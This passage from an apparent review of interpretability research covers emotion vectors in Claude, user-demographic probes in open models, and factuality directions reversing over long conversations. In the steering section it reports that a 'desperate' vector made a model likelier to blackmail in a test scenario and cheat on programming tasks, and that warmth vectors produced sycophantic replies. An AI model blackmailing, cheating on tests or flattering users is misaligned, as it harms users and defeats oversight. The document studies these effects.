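They then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the vectors over those tokens. The values at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the values in the reply, while those at the user's full stop correlated at 0.59. The colon is the same token in every prompt, so differences in its values between prompts must come from what the model computed from the earlier text. The emotion at the colon seems to be that of the reply the model is about to write.

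Emotion activations at the user's full stop still predict those in the reply moderately well, perhaps because replies tend to continue the user's subject. Eight prompts are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The same general pattern appears in a longer transcript, in which a user is wildly excited to be talking to an AI. "Happy" is active in both speakers' turns, but "calm" is active only in the Assistant's measured answer, starting at the colon before it.

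### Present speaker and other speaker

So far, a single set of vectors has represented the feelings of whoever is speaking. But when the model replies to an angry user, it has to use information about the user's anger without making its reply angry. To find out how it does this, Sofroniew and colleagues needed conversations in which the two speakers' feelings varied independently.

The researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. The dialogues had to show these emotions through tone and word choice without naming them. Because the assignments were random, the researchers could average over all dialogues with a melancholy assistant, whatever the human felt. They did the same for the human's emotions, and averaged the human's turns and the assistant's turns separately, which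 gave four vectors for each of the 171 emotions.

| | On the Human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two vectors in the top row of the table are nearly orthogonal, so the model does not keep the user's feelings in a fixed place. Vectors with the same label are similar. The vector for "the Human is angry", read on the Human's turn, closely resembles the one for "the Assistant is angry", read on the Assistant's turn, and the two other-speaker vectors resemble each other just as closely. At any point in the dialogue, the model thus has one direction for the anger of the person speaking and a different one for the anger of the person listening, and the two parties exchange directions when the turn changes. The entity slots for personality traits work the same way.

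Sofroniew and colleagues then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", both in a bare transcript and in a story told by the Assistant. The vectors hardly changed. The model apparently uses the same vectors for itself, its user and two other speakers, although the researchers can't rule out that their method missed an additional representation specific to the Assistant.

Among the 171 emotions, those that are close together in one set of vectors are generally close together in the other. The vectors from the original stories are closer to the present-speaker set. On texts with implied emotions, the activity of the original story vectors and the present-speaker vectors agreed fairly well (a mean R² of 0.66). The results about the user's full stop and the colon are therefore mostly about the person whose turn it is.

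Other-speaker vectors are harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors also seem to contain information about how the present speaker might react, and they suggest that the model could have circuits that regulate the emotional course of a conversation. The dialogues make this reaction hard to separate from the other person's feelings. An assistant will probably apologise to an angry user and choose its words carefully, so the average over such turns reflects both the user's anger and how one talks to an angry person. Dialogues in which the speaker hasn't noticed the other person's anger would help separate the two.

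### Local and lasting emotions

The emotion vectors represent the emotion that matters for the current words and the ones about to come. When Claude writes a story, for example, they represent the character's feelings, and may return to the Assistant's once the story is over. By contrast, people who receive terrible news remain sad while they read a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more stable representation of a speaker's emotion, one that a probe could detect at every token of the speaker's turn, even when the words don't express that emotion. They created dialogues in five conditions, each with an introduction that describes a character's emotional state. They trained one logistic regression on activations from all five conditions to classify 15 emotions, and held back a tenth of the data for testing. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067.

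| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides the emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story | 0.760 |
| Discusses other people | 0.826 |

The researchers distrust the probe despite these figures, which show that it can read even feelings the character conceals. When they ran it over a large set of natural documents, it was never more than weakly active, and the passages with the highest values had little recognisable emotional content. They think it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues instead of a general representation of a person's underlying feelings.

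The accuracies also give some reason for doubt. The probe did better when speakers were hiding their feelings or discussing somebody else than when they were expressing their feelings, which is the reverse of what we would expect from a probe for a speaker's feelings. It did worst by far in neutral conversation, where the text has the fewest clues. We would expect these results if the probe relied partly on how a model writes when asked for a character with a secret emotion. A text-only baseline on the same dialogues would help to test this.

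The search did find a representation of what the researchers call deflected emotion, which is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. A reader might need something similar to understand Ben's remark to Ana.

If the model keeps no running record, it has to recover a person's feelings when they become relevant. To see whether it does, the researchers wrote 16 short texts in which one person feels one emotion, another person feels a different one, and a later sentence mentions both again. Suppose that sentence refers to a calm friend only as "her". At that word, the "calm" vector is barely active in the early layers but becomes active in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The pronoun carries no emotion of its own, so attention must have brought the information from earlier in the text.

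This looks like the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found for beliefs, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because vector readings at the pronoun don't show how the model retrieves the information. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if the model represents a character's lasting emotional state, it may do so only in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it, or in a non-linear form that their probes can't read. They add that a transformer needs a persistent state less than a brain does, because it can attend directly to any earlier token.

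When researchers monitor how a model represents a user's distress, a single low reading is weak evidence that the model lacks this information. The model may have it but not be using it at that token.

### Steering and sycophancy

The simplest test of whether the vectors influence the model is to ask "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" is, and to let the model continue from "He feels". Without steering, the model described a frustrated man gripping his hair with both hands. With the "calm" vector added, it described a man leaning back comfortably with his hands behind his head. Steering with a vector reliably raised the probability of the matching emotion word and lowered the probability of the others. The vectors can change what the model attributes to a person, but any vector that promotes the word "calm" would have this effect, so the test doesn't show what else the vector represents.

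Sycophancy is a harder test because it doesn't depend on emotional vocabulary. It means agreeing with users or seeking their approval at the expense of accuracy. Sofroniew and colleagues used an evaluation in which users make claims that are very unlikely to be true. One user believes that his late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. In the unsteered reply, the "loving" vector was strongly active where the model acknowledged the comfort the user finds in this, and less active where it explained that human brains are very good at finding patterns.

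The researchers then steered the model and scored its replies for sycophancy and for harshness, which they define as unnecessary criticism or negativity. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the replies more sycophantic, while steering away made them less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made them harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy, depending on the steering strength.

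In one prompt, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. By default, Claude politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, proposed a test with a dated painting and a witness, and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at a tenth of the typical length of the activations, Claude spoke of extraordinary intuition and a gift, and advised the user to paint sunrises. When they subtracted the same vector, Claude raised much the same objections as it did by default, but more bluntly and without any sympathy for the fear. Subtracting the "calm" vector made it swear at the user, say they were having a mental breakdown, and tell them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

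Steering away from warmth therefore does more than remove flattery from the default reply. Sofroniew and colleagues see a trade-off, and propose that developers train models to disagree honestly and warmly, as a trusted adviser would. The researchers changed the emotional tone of the Assistant's side, and its treatment of the user changed too, but the experiment doesn't show how far the model relies on what it has registered about the user's feelings. The same kind of steering with "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks.

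Training also changes this emotional tone. The researchers compared the model before and after post-training on a message from a user who says they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens. After post-training, vectors such as "listless" and "sullen" were more active just before the reply, and "smug" and "delighted" were less active. The earlier version's reply began by calling the user's trust an honour, while the later version's began with concern about the user's isolation. Post-training shifted the vectors in nearly the same way on neutral questions (the shifts correlate at 0.90), so most of the change is a general move towards a more subdued tone rather than a specific response to lonely users.

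Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of an emotional person and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They stress that functional emotions "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". The philosophical paper *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the study as evidence for emotion concepts, not for complete artificial emotions. The vectors offer little support for a stronger reading, since the "afraid" vector activates in the same way for a story character, a user and the Assistant.

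### Emotions in open models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) ran related experiments on ten smaller open models from five families. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events, each labelled with the emotion the person reported, and had the models name the emotion as the next word. They analysed only the cases where the model's answer matched the label, at least 2,700 per model.

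Linear probes for emotion at the last token became more accurate up to about the middle layers and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. When Tak and colleagues used interchange interventions to copy the residual stream from one description into another, the emotion transferred from the middle layers onwards. This could simply mean that the model has already computed its answer by then. Copying just the attention output was more informative, because it transferred the emotion only in a narrow band, layers 9 to 11 in the 1B model. In the same region, the last token began to attend to the emotionally important words. The researchers infer that attention gathers the emotional information there and that the MLPs then process it.

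They also tested why the model chooses a particular emotion. According to appraisal theory in psychology, people's emotions depend on how they evaluate an event. If something unpleasant is another person's fault they tend to feel anger, and if it is their own fault, guilt. The people who described the events had also rated them on 23 such appraisals. Tak and colleagues fitted a direction v_a to each appraisal and kept only the part that the other appraisals don't share:

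z_a = (I − P) v_a

Here P projects onto the space that the other appraisal directions span. Adding the direction for "someone else is responsible" at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made "guilt" more common. The same edits produced implausible results in early layers and had no effect in late ones.

This goes further than pushing a model towards an emotion word, since the researchers changed a reason for the emotion and got the emotion that the theory predicts. The result isn't conclusive, because the ratings and the emotions in the data are closely related, and Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may correlate with the emotions in the model without causing them.

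Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) studied Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*. Earlier studies disagreed about whether emotions appear in the early or the middle layers, and Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute much of this disagreement to the prompt. For tweets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached at most 57 percent accuracy across six emotions when the prompt contained only the text, and 81 percent when it also asked for the emotion. The model keeps the emotion information up to the last layer if the next word has to be an emotion, but otherwise other information can replace it before then. This agrees with the finding that the vectors in Claude are local.

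They also found that emotion vectors transfer between collections of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used a fear vector derived from scenarios written by a language model to identify which of two descriptions of real events expressed fear. Its accuracy was 95 percent, where chance is 50 percent, compared with 92 percent for a vector derived from the descriptions themselves. This gives some support to the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, whose vectors also come from generated stories, although shared vocabulary could explain part of the transfer.

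On dialogues, the probe was correct about 70 percent of the time in the 1B version of Llama and always correct in the later layers of the 8B version. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that smaller models struggle because the two speakers can be in different emotional states and keep taking turns. But people often disagree about these labels, so the perfect score is surprising and needs an independent check.

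The two studies of open models disagree about how many layers carry information about emotion. Tak and colleagues found it in a narrow band, but Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that it is spread over many layers. They rarely managed to transfer an emotion by copying the outputs of attention or the MLPs, even over five layers at once, whereas copying the whole residual stream worked. The narrow band may therefore depend on the prompt or the data.

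Maheswaran and Desarkar also tested whether models that represent emotions consistently can reason about them. They used EmoBench, in which the model reads about more complicated situations and chooses which of six emotions one of the people involved would feel. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 26.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 42.5 percent when it first reasoned in writing. For Gemma-2-9B, reasoning raised the score only from 43.5 to 45.5 percent. When the prompt also stated the true cause of the emotion, Llama's score with reasoning rose to 62 percent, which suggests that much of its difficulty lay in identifying that cause.

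## What a model infers about the person it is talking to

A message reveals more about its writer than feelings. Someone who asks a chatbot for help planning a trip to Lisbon may not mention being a retired teacher, but the spelling, wording and subject of the message hint at age, education and income. Researchers call a model's internal representation of such traits a user model. It differs from the representation of whose turn it is, which the template marks explicitly, and from a record of what the user believes about a particular fact. If a chat model has a user model and uses it, two people who ask the same question may unknowingly get different answers because of who they seem to be.

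### Probes for age, gender, education and income

The claim that chat models build a representation of the user comes mainly from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They looked for representations of four user attributes in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta: age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (male or female), education (some schooling, high school, or college and beyond) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper).

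The researchers had no collection of real chats that recorded user attributes such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. In a typical instruction, they told the model that the user was male and asked for a conversation that reflects his gender. As a check, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the finished conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88 percent of the time for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. They tried to include non-binary users but dropped the category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

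Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the residual stream. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished assistant message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. These probes measure what the model can infer about the user when prompted to. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the last token of the user's own message, to measure what information about the user is present when the model is about to answer an ordinary request. On held-out conversations, the reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96.

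Asking the model directly worked much less well. When asked in a user message about the user's gender, Llama-2-Chat declined to guess in 88 percent of the conversations. In one example that the researchers traced layer by layer, the middle layers favoured the right word, but the last two replaced it with the start of a refusal.

The researchers then steered the model with the probes' weight vectors, adding a vector at layers 20 to 29, with a strength of 8, for each new token of the reply. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, steered in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 match each reply to the user it suited. GPT-4 was right for 93 to 100 percent of the questions with the control vectors and 80 to 93 percent with the reading vectors, compared with the 50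 percent expected from guessing.

In one example, a user in Los Angeles asked how best to get to Hawaii. The model suggested both direct and connecting flights without steering, but claimed that no direct flights existed when steered with the vector for low socioeconomic status.

### Counting words works about as well

Chen and colleagues used conversations written to show the attribute, so the words alone might reveal it. Garg measured how much the words reveal, using a classifier whose only input is how often each word, pair of words and string of two to four characters occurs in a conversation.

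| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text-only floor | Floor when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe lies within the floor's 95 percent confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The floor is about as high when the classifier gets only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the imagined users write. It drops when one model's conversations serve for training and the other's for testing. Part of what gives the attribute away is therefore the habits of the model that wrote the conversation, which have nothing to do with the kind of person it was imitating. (The released data contain no conversations about education by Llama.)

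On Garg's scale, the reading probe for gender recovers about a quarter of the headroom, the distance from the floor to the ceiling:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

Garg's own figure, from unrounded scores, is 0.27. He can't calculate how well the best possible reader would do, so he sets the ceiling to 1, its highest possible value. For the control probe, U is −0.09.

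Values like these are hard to interpret by themselves because the gap between floor and ceiling is so small. The confidence interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89, which would give a U of 0.45, to 0.94, which would give 0. U is just as sensitive to the ceiling. GPT-4's labels differed from the assigned gender 7 percent of the time even though it had the whole conversation, so perfect accuracy may be impossible. Lowering the ceiling to 0.96 would double U to 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' test set of 480 conversations, the two percentage points between probe and floor amount to about ten conversations. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores in this case instead of using U.

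The published accuracies don't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. They are consistent with one, but a classifier that only counts words and letters gets nearly the same scores. To find out, researchers need data in which the wording doesn't reveal the user's attributes.

Chen and colleagues report that the probes generally become more accurate in deeper layers, and they take this as a sign that the probes don't simply pick up the raw text. But a reading probe always takes its input from the same word, "is", at the end of the same sentence. Before the first layer, the vector there is identical for every conversation, so accuracy has to start at chance. It then rises as attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and it would rise even if that information were only traces of particular words.

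Another of their tests is harder to explain by word counts alone. They applied the gender probes, without further training, to comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known from labels they had attached to their names. Using five comments per person, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, where chance is 0.5. These users weren't role-playing, and their comments look quite different from the training conversations. Word counts learned on GPT-3.5's conversations are already much less predictive on Llama's, so they would probably do worse still on Reddit. However, Garg's re-analysis doesn't cover this test, and without a word-count baseline it is unclear how much of the 0.85 comes from the model.

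### How far steering answers the objection

If a classifier that only counts words also scores well, the probes' accuracy is weaker evidence of what the model infers about the user. The steering results still hold, because counting words can't change what the model writes. Steering along the control probes' directions does change how Llama-2-Chat answers, whatever those probes picked up.

It is unclear whether the probe vectors change the model's answers by changing what it has inferred about its user. Wealthy users in the training conversations presumably talk about expensive things, so a direction learned from those conversations may partly represent expensive things in general. Adding it throughout the reply would then produce more expensive recommendations regardless of who asked. Chen and colleagues made this more likely by choosing questions whose answers could plausibly vary with the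 attribute. They also compared the two kinds of probe vector only with each other, not with random directions or with a direction for the income of someone the user merely mentions. If a direction for a mentioned person's income steered the answers equally well, the results could be explained without assuming that the model represents its user. The Hawaii answer involved more than a change of vocabulary, because the model made a false statement about which flights exist, but steering it towards the topic of cheap travel might be enough to produce that answer.

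The reading probes are more accurate and carry over better to Reddit, but the control vectors steer the model more effectively. The best direction for reading an attribute is therefore not the one that affects the answers most.

Chen and colleagues also collected evidence without any intervention, by having 19 people chat with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' output. After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent). One man asked what to wear to a friend's birthday party and got suggestions for dresses, while the dashboard showed him as female. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the user but matched the model's behaviour. The match could mean that the probe reads an attribute the model has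 inferred and acts on, but a conversation about party outfits could also have pushed both the probe and the recommendations in a feminine direction.

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, extended the work to several open chat models and again found linear directions for the four attributes. It added a causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the answer passes through a particular part of the model. This is closer to the test needed to answer the objection, because it measures whether cues in the text affect the answer through the user model. The results suggest that some of the effect does pass through it. The researchers describe the measurement as delicate, because the cues to a user's identity are subtle and mixed with other variables that could affect the answer.

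### Stated identity and stereotype

Controlling every word the user writes separates the cues more cleanly. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) criticise the synthetic conversations of the 2024 study because they convey the user's attribute mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user opens with a neutral greeting or states an identity, such as being 16 years old, then asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The items are either neutral, like bread and water, or stereotypically associated with a group, like beer with men.

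In the four combinations that matter, the user states an identity and discusses neutral topics, states no identity and discusses neutral topics, states no identity and discusses topics stereotypically associated with a group, or states one identity and discusses topics associated with another. The conversations cover 13 groups defined by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, and the models are Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

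The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for introductions that reveal nothing. They then added the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) at several points in the conversation and applied the probes there. As a second measure, they compared the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, such as "female" or "male".

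All three models largely retained the identity a user had stated through six rounds about neutral items. When the user had stated none, all three inferred one from the stereotyped items, particularly for gender and race. Neplenbroek and colleagues call this implicit personalisation. For several groups, the models did this even when the inference contradicted the user's introduction. In one example, a user says he is a man and then discusses clothing design, and Gemma ends up treating him as a woman.

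Much of Garg's objection does not apply to this result. A word-counting classifier trained on the introductions would never have seen "clothing design" and so could not use it. The probe responds to the hobby because the model has learned from its training text to associate it with women, and that association moves the activations in the same direction as an explicit statement does. The direction may still represent femininity in general rather than the user's gender. The templates always present the hobby as the user's own, and giving it to a sister or a colleague instead would test whether the model attributes it to the right person.

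Neplenbroek and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' weights towards the user's stated identity, which effectively countered the stereotypes. Some models would not state the user's demographic group when asked, even though the probes and the surprise measure showed that the models contained that information. So an assistant's refusal to guess is poor evidence that it has inferred nothing.

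### Conversations with real people

Template users mention one stereotyped item after another, which few people do. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) instead studies conversations by real people who had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. One collection has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 by participants in India and the United States.

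The researchers ended each conversation with a question whose answer could have important consequences. There were 50 questions in each of five domains: whether the user qualifies for a benefit, whether they should seek medical attention, whether they have a certain legal right, what salary they should ask for, and what position the model takes on political issues. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered the questions.

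The conversation has a large effect on the models' advice, but the user's demographic group accounts for very little of it. Many differences between groups were statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with thousands of conversations, but they were tiny. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged 342 dollars a year and never exceeded 883. In the other domains, the models answered at most two of the 50 questions differently for the most distinct groups. Individual conversations could shift the recommended salary by up to 20,000 dollars and the share of yes answers by up to 50 percentage points.

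The models also had trouble telling who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, guessed seven user attributes from each conversation in the first collection. It did better than always naming the most common group only for gender (59 against 50 percent) and English proficiency (70 against 59 percent). Linear probes on Llama and Gemma did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. When the researchers balanced the data and used the probes to distinguish between two groups, the best scores were around 70 out of 100. With all the groups included, the best were around 40. These scores are well below those on the synthetic conversations. The researchers also compared the probes with guessing, not with a text-only classifier, so even this small advantage may come from the words in the conversations.

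The researchers then used regression models to find out which features of a conversation predict the advice that follows. The features included the user's attributes, the emotions expressed, the readability of the text and the topic. Topic was the strongest predictor. Whether the earlier conversation was about job hunting or travel affected the salary recommendation more than the user's age or gender did. Demographic groups differ in what they talk about, so a model that reacts only to the topic will still treat the groups slightly differently, without inferring anything about the user. The direction of the effect was often hard to predict.

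This weakens the case that a user model explains unequal answers in real chats, but doesn't rule it out. The probes had to predict what users had said about themselves, and a model can infer those traits incorrectly. If Gemma consistently represents a man who likes clothing design as a woman, a probe for his actual gender will fail, even though Gemma has a representation of him that may well influence its answer.

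### Writing style and the name at the end

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) compared a cue that users give unintentionally with one that almost states a gender. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version uses features that linguists find more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other is direct and uses "I". For 57 of 60 sampled rewrites, at least two of three human raters judged that the rewrite still asked for the same thing as the original.

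Four models tended to answer the first version in plainer and less formal language, most clearly for emails and job applications. On every measure of complexity, the request explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the reply, and usually much less, so the models weren't simply copying the request's style. The first version also contained many times more polite expressions, but this politeness didn't carry over to the replies at all.

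In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a particular name, using the ten most common women's and men's names in the 1990 US census. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure of the reply, but the effect of writing style stayed as large as before.

They also trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The probes identified the writing style with an accuracy of 0.988 at layer 5 and the gender of the name with 0.717, where guessing gives 0.5. The style score is not informative, because GPT-4 had inserted the hedges and tag questions on purpose and a word count would find them too. The gender score is more interesting, because the gender of the name is weakly decodable but doesn't appear to affect the answer. This would be another case of a model holding information it doesn't use, but the two findings may concern different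 models. The activations came from Llama, and the replies came from GPT-4 unless the researchers state otherwise.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat writing style as a proxy for gender, partly because probes for style and for the name are most accurate at the same layer. But a layer can hold thousands of directions, and the researchers conclude that style and the name occupy largely separate ones. Their interchange interventions don't settle whether models use style this way. Swapping in activations from the other version of the request changed the output most in the first eight layers, including layer 0, where the probes were no better than chance. Swapping activations that early is roughly equivalent to replacing the text of the request with that of the other version.

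The results fit a simpler explanation, in which the model responds to a hesitant, informal request with a less formal document and never represents the writer as a woman. The distinction may matter little to the people affected, since a woman who hedges gets a plainer cover letter either way, and hiding her name won't help. But trying to remove the disparity by deleting a gender direction could fail if the effect doesn't depend on one.

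### Asking the model what it believes about its user

All of these probes except the ones for writing style target real or assigned facts about the user. A model's picture of its user may contain mistakes, so the more relevant target is the model's own description of the person. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this target that compresses the model's beliefs about its user into a short vector that researchers can read and write back.

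The researchers chose 13 attributes, including gender, continent, education, income, emotional state and trust in AI. For each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave each option. They varied the wording, rotated the options because models tend to favour certain letters, and averaged the results. They treat the resulting distribution b for each attribute as the model's belief.

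The method then uses two copies of the same model, neither of which changes during training. The first copy, the teacher, processes the conversation. A matrix A compresses its activations h at the last token into a vector of 128 numbers:

v = A h

The second copy, the student, gets a question about the user but not the conversation. A matrix B adds the compressed vector to its activations at the same layer:

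h′ = h_student + B v

The student's answer is another distribution, b̂. Training adjusts only A and B, to make the student's answer match the belief that the model expressed when it had the conversation in front of it:

loss = average of KL(b ‖ b̂)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The student receives no other information about the conversation, so everything it gets right about the user must come through those 128 numbers. The researchers trained the matrices for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on about 50,000 texts, roughly half from real chats and half adversarial prompts.

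To test reading, they trained linear probes to predict the model's favoured answer from v and, for comparison, from the full activations, which are 32 times longer. To test writing, they computed the average v for each of two values of an attribute, such as male and female, added the difference between the averages through B, and counted how often this changed the answer to the target value. The figures in the table are percentages.

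| Model | Accuracy of reading from v | Accuracy of reading from the full activations | Answers changed by writing to v | Answers changed by steering the full activations | Answers changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 80 | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75 | 79 | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 76 | 80 | 44 | 21 | 15 |

The short vector keeps nearly everything that a linear probe can read from the full activations, and it steers the models far better. The matrix B contributes to the steering, which became less effective for 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo when the researchers replaced B with a random matrix and left v unchanged. Writing to the vector also changed ordinary text, including who was the hero of a story or which film the model recommended. How readily a model refuses a request depends partly on the intentions it attributes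 to the user.

The control is not very selective. In Llama, changing one attribute flipped an average of 37 percent of the answers about the other twelve. Some of this could come from stereotypes, if the model infers that a poorer user is also less educated, or from a vector that doesn't separate the attributes properly.

The large advantage over ordinary steering is also less surprising than it looks in the table, because A and B were trained to produce answers to these multiple-choice questions and then tested on the same kind of question. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results on learned directions suggest that such training can find a direction with a stronger effect than anything the model uses on its own. The stories and film recommendations are better evidence because the method wasn't trained on them, but they are individual examples.

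For reading, the comparison with random vectors leaves Garg's question open. Topic and wording may predict what a model will say about its user as well as they predict the assigned labels in the older conversations, and a text-only baseline for the model's beliefs would show whether they do. Accuracy also overstates how well the probes do, because the answers are lopsided. Llama labels 94 percent of users as university-educated, so a probe that always gave that answer would rarely be wrong. On a measure that weights rare and common answers equally, the probes on v score between 0.66 and 0.68, against 0.32 for random vectors.

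It is also unclear how settled these beliefs are. When Holmov and colleagues reworded a question and rearranged its options, 72 to 78 percent of the answers agreed with the most common one. The model may form some of the beliefs only when a question requires it to choose. But the student can use the activations that the matrix A reads at the end of the conversation, before the model has received any question, so at least the information for the answers must be present by then.

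Following the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts*, Holmov and colleagues trained probes on template prompts that open with an explicit cue, such as the user remarking that they don't have much money. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the beliefs that the models had formed in natural conversations, not far above the 0.34 expected from guessing. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better, scoring 0.58 to 0.72 on the template prompts. The models therefore seem to represent a trait differently when the user states it than when the models infer it from the conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found more overlap between the two representations, perhaps because they inserted a sentence about the user's identity before reading the activations, which would lead the model to put both kinds of evidence into the same form.

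In all three models, a user's compressed vector points in nearly the same direction as the average over all users, with a cosine of 0.89 to 0.92. The probes classify that average, with little confidence, as a European man with a middle income and no political leaning. The mix of people in the chat data probably shaped this average. The part of the vector that differs between users is similar across the models. Holmov and colleagues rotated one model's vectors to align with another's, then tested conversations where the two models disagreed about the user. The second model's probe recovered the first model's inference about the user from the aligned vector in 53 to 54 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent after a random rotation.

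## What happens to these representations as a conversation goes on

Researchers usually fit a probe or a steering vector on short texts, such as a paragraph, a single question or a few turns of chat. Real conversations can run much longer, and people change their minds, change the subject or persuade the model to play a role. A direction that separates true from false answers at the start may classify true answers as false and false ones as true by the end, as Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B.

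### Opposite day

The researchers applied their factuality classifier to both possible answers, "Yes" and "No", for every question, so they could also measure how the model represents an answer it wouldn't give. The classifier's score φ is high when an answer's activations resemble those of factual answers. To summarise a set of questions q, they added up the differences between the factual answer a⁺ and the non-factual answer a⁻:

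margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The margin is positive when the factual answers lie further towards the "factual" end of the direction than the non-factual ones, and negative when the order is reversed.

A very short conversation was enough to cause this. A user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies then gave wrong answers to two questions, as instructed, such as agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. After that, the margin for unrelated science questions became negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

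The classifier may have learned which answer is appropriate rather than which is factual, so it would be rash to conclude that the model had come to represent falsehoods as true. The appropriate answer is nearly always the factual one in ordinary chats, but not on opposite day. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by the real facts, so that the classifier had to find a direction that works in both situations. They used this more robust direction in the main experiments.

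### Two conversations about consciousness and chakras

In one of the main conversations, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, a user and a language model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, centres of energy in some Indian religious traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers put Gemma's name into these scripts and replayed them, then added a question and an answer at different points to measure the margin.

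The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic had become negative by the end of each conversation. For instance, the claim that the model has subjective experiences now lay on the factual side. The reversal appeared in nearly all layers from the point where the classifier becomes reliable, somewhat more than a third of the way through the model.

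Gemma's own answers changed as well. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

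The chakras result is easier to interpret than the one on machine consciousness, where people disagree about which answers are factual. Some of the change also spread beyond the topic. After the chakras conversation, Gemma made many more mistakes about what it is.

Replaying a script might have caused the reversal by putting the model in a situation it would never have reached on its own. To check this, the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation, let Gemma write its own replies, and got a similar result.

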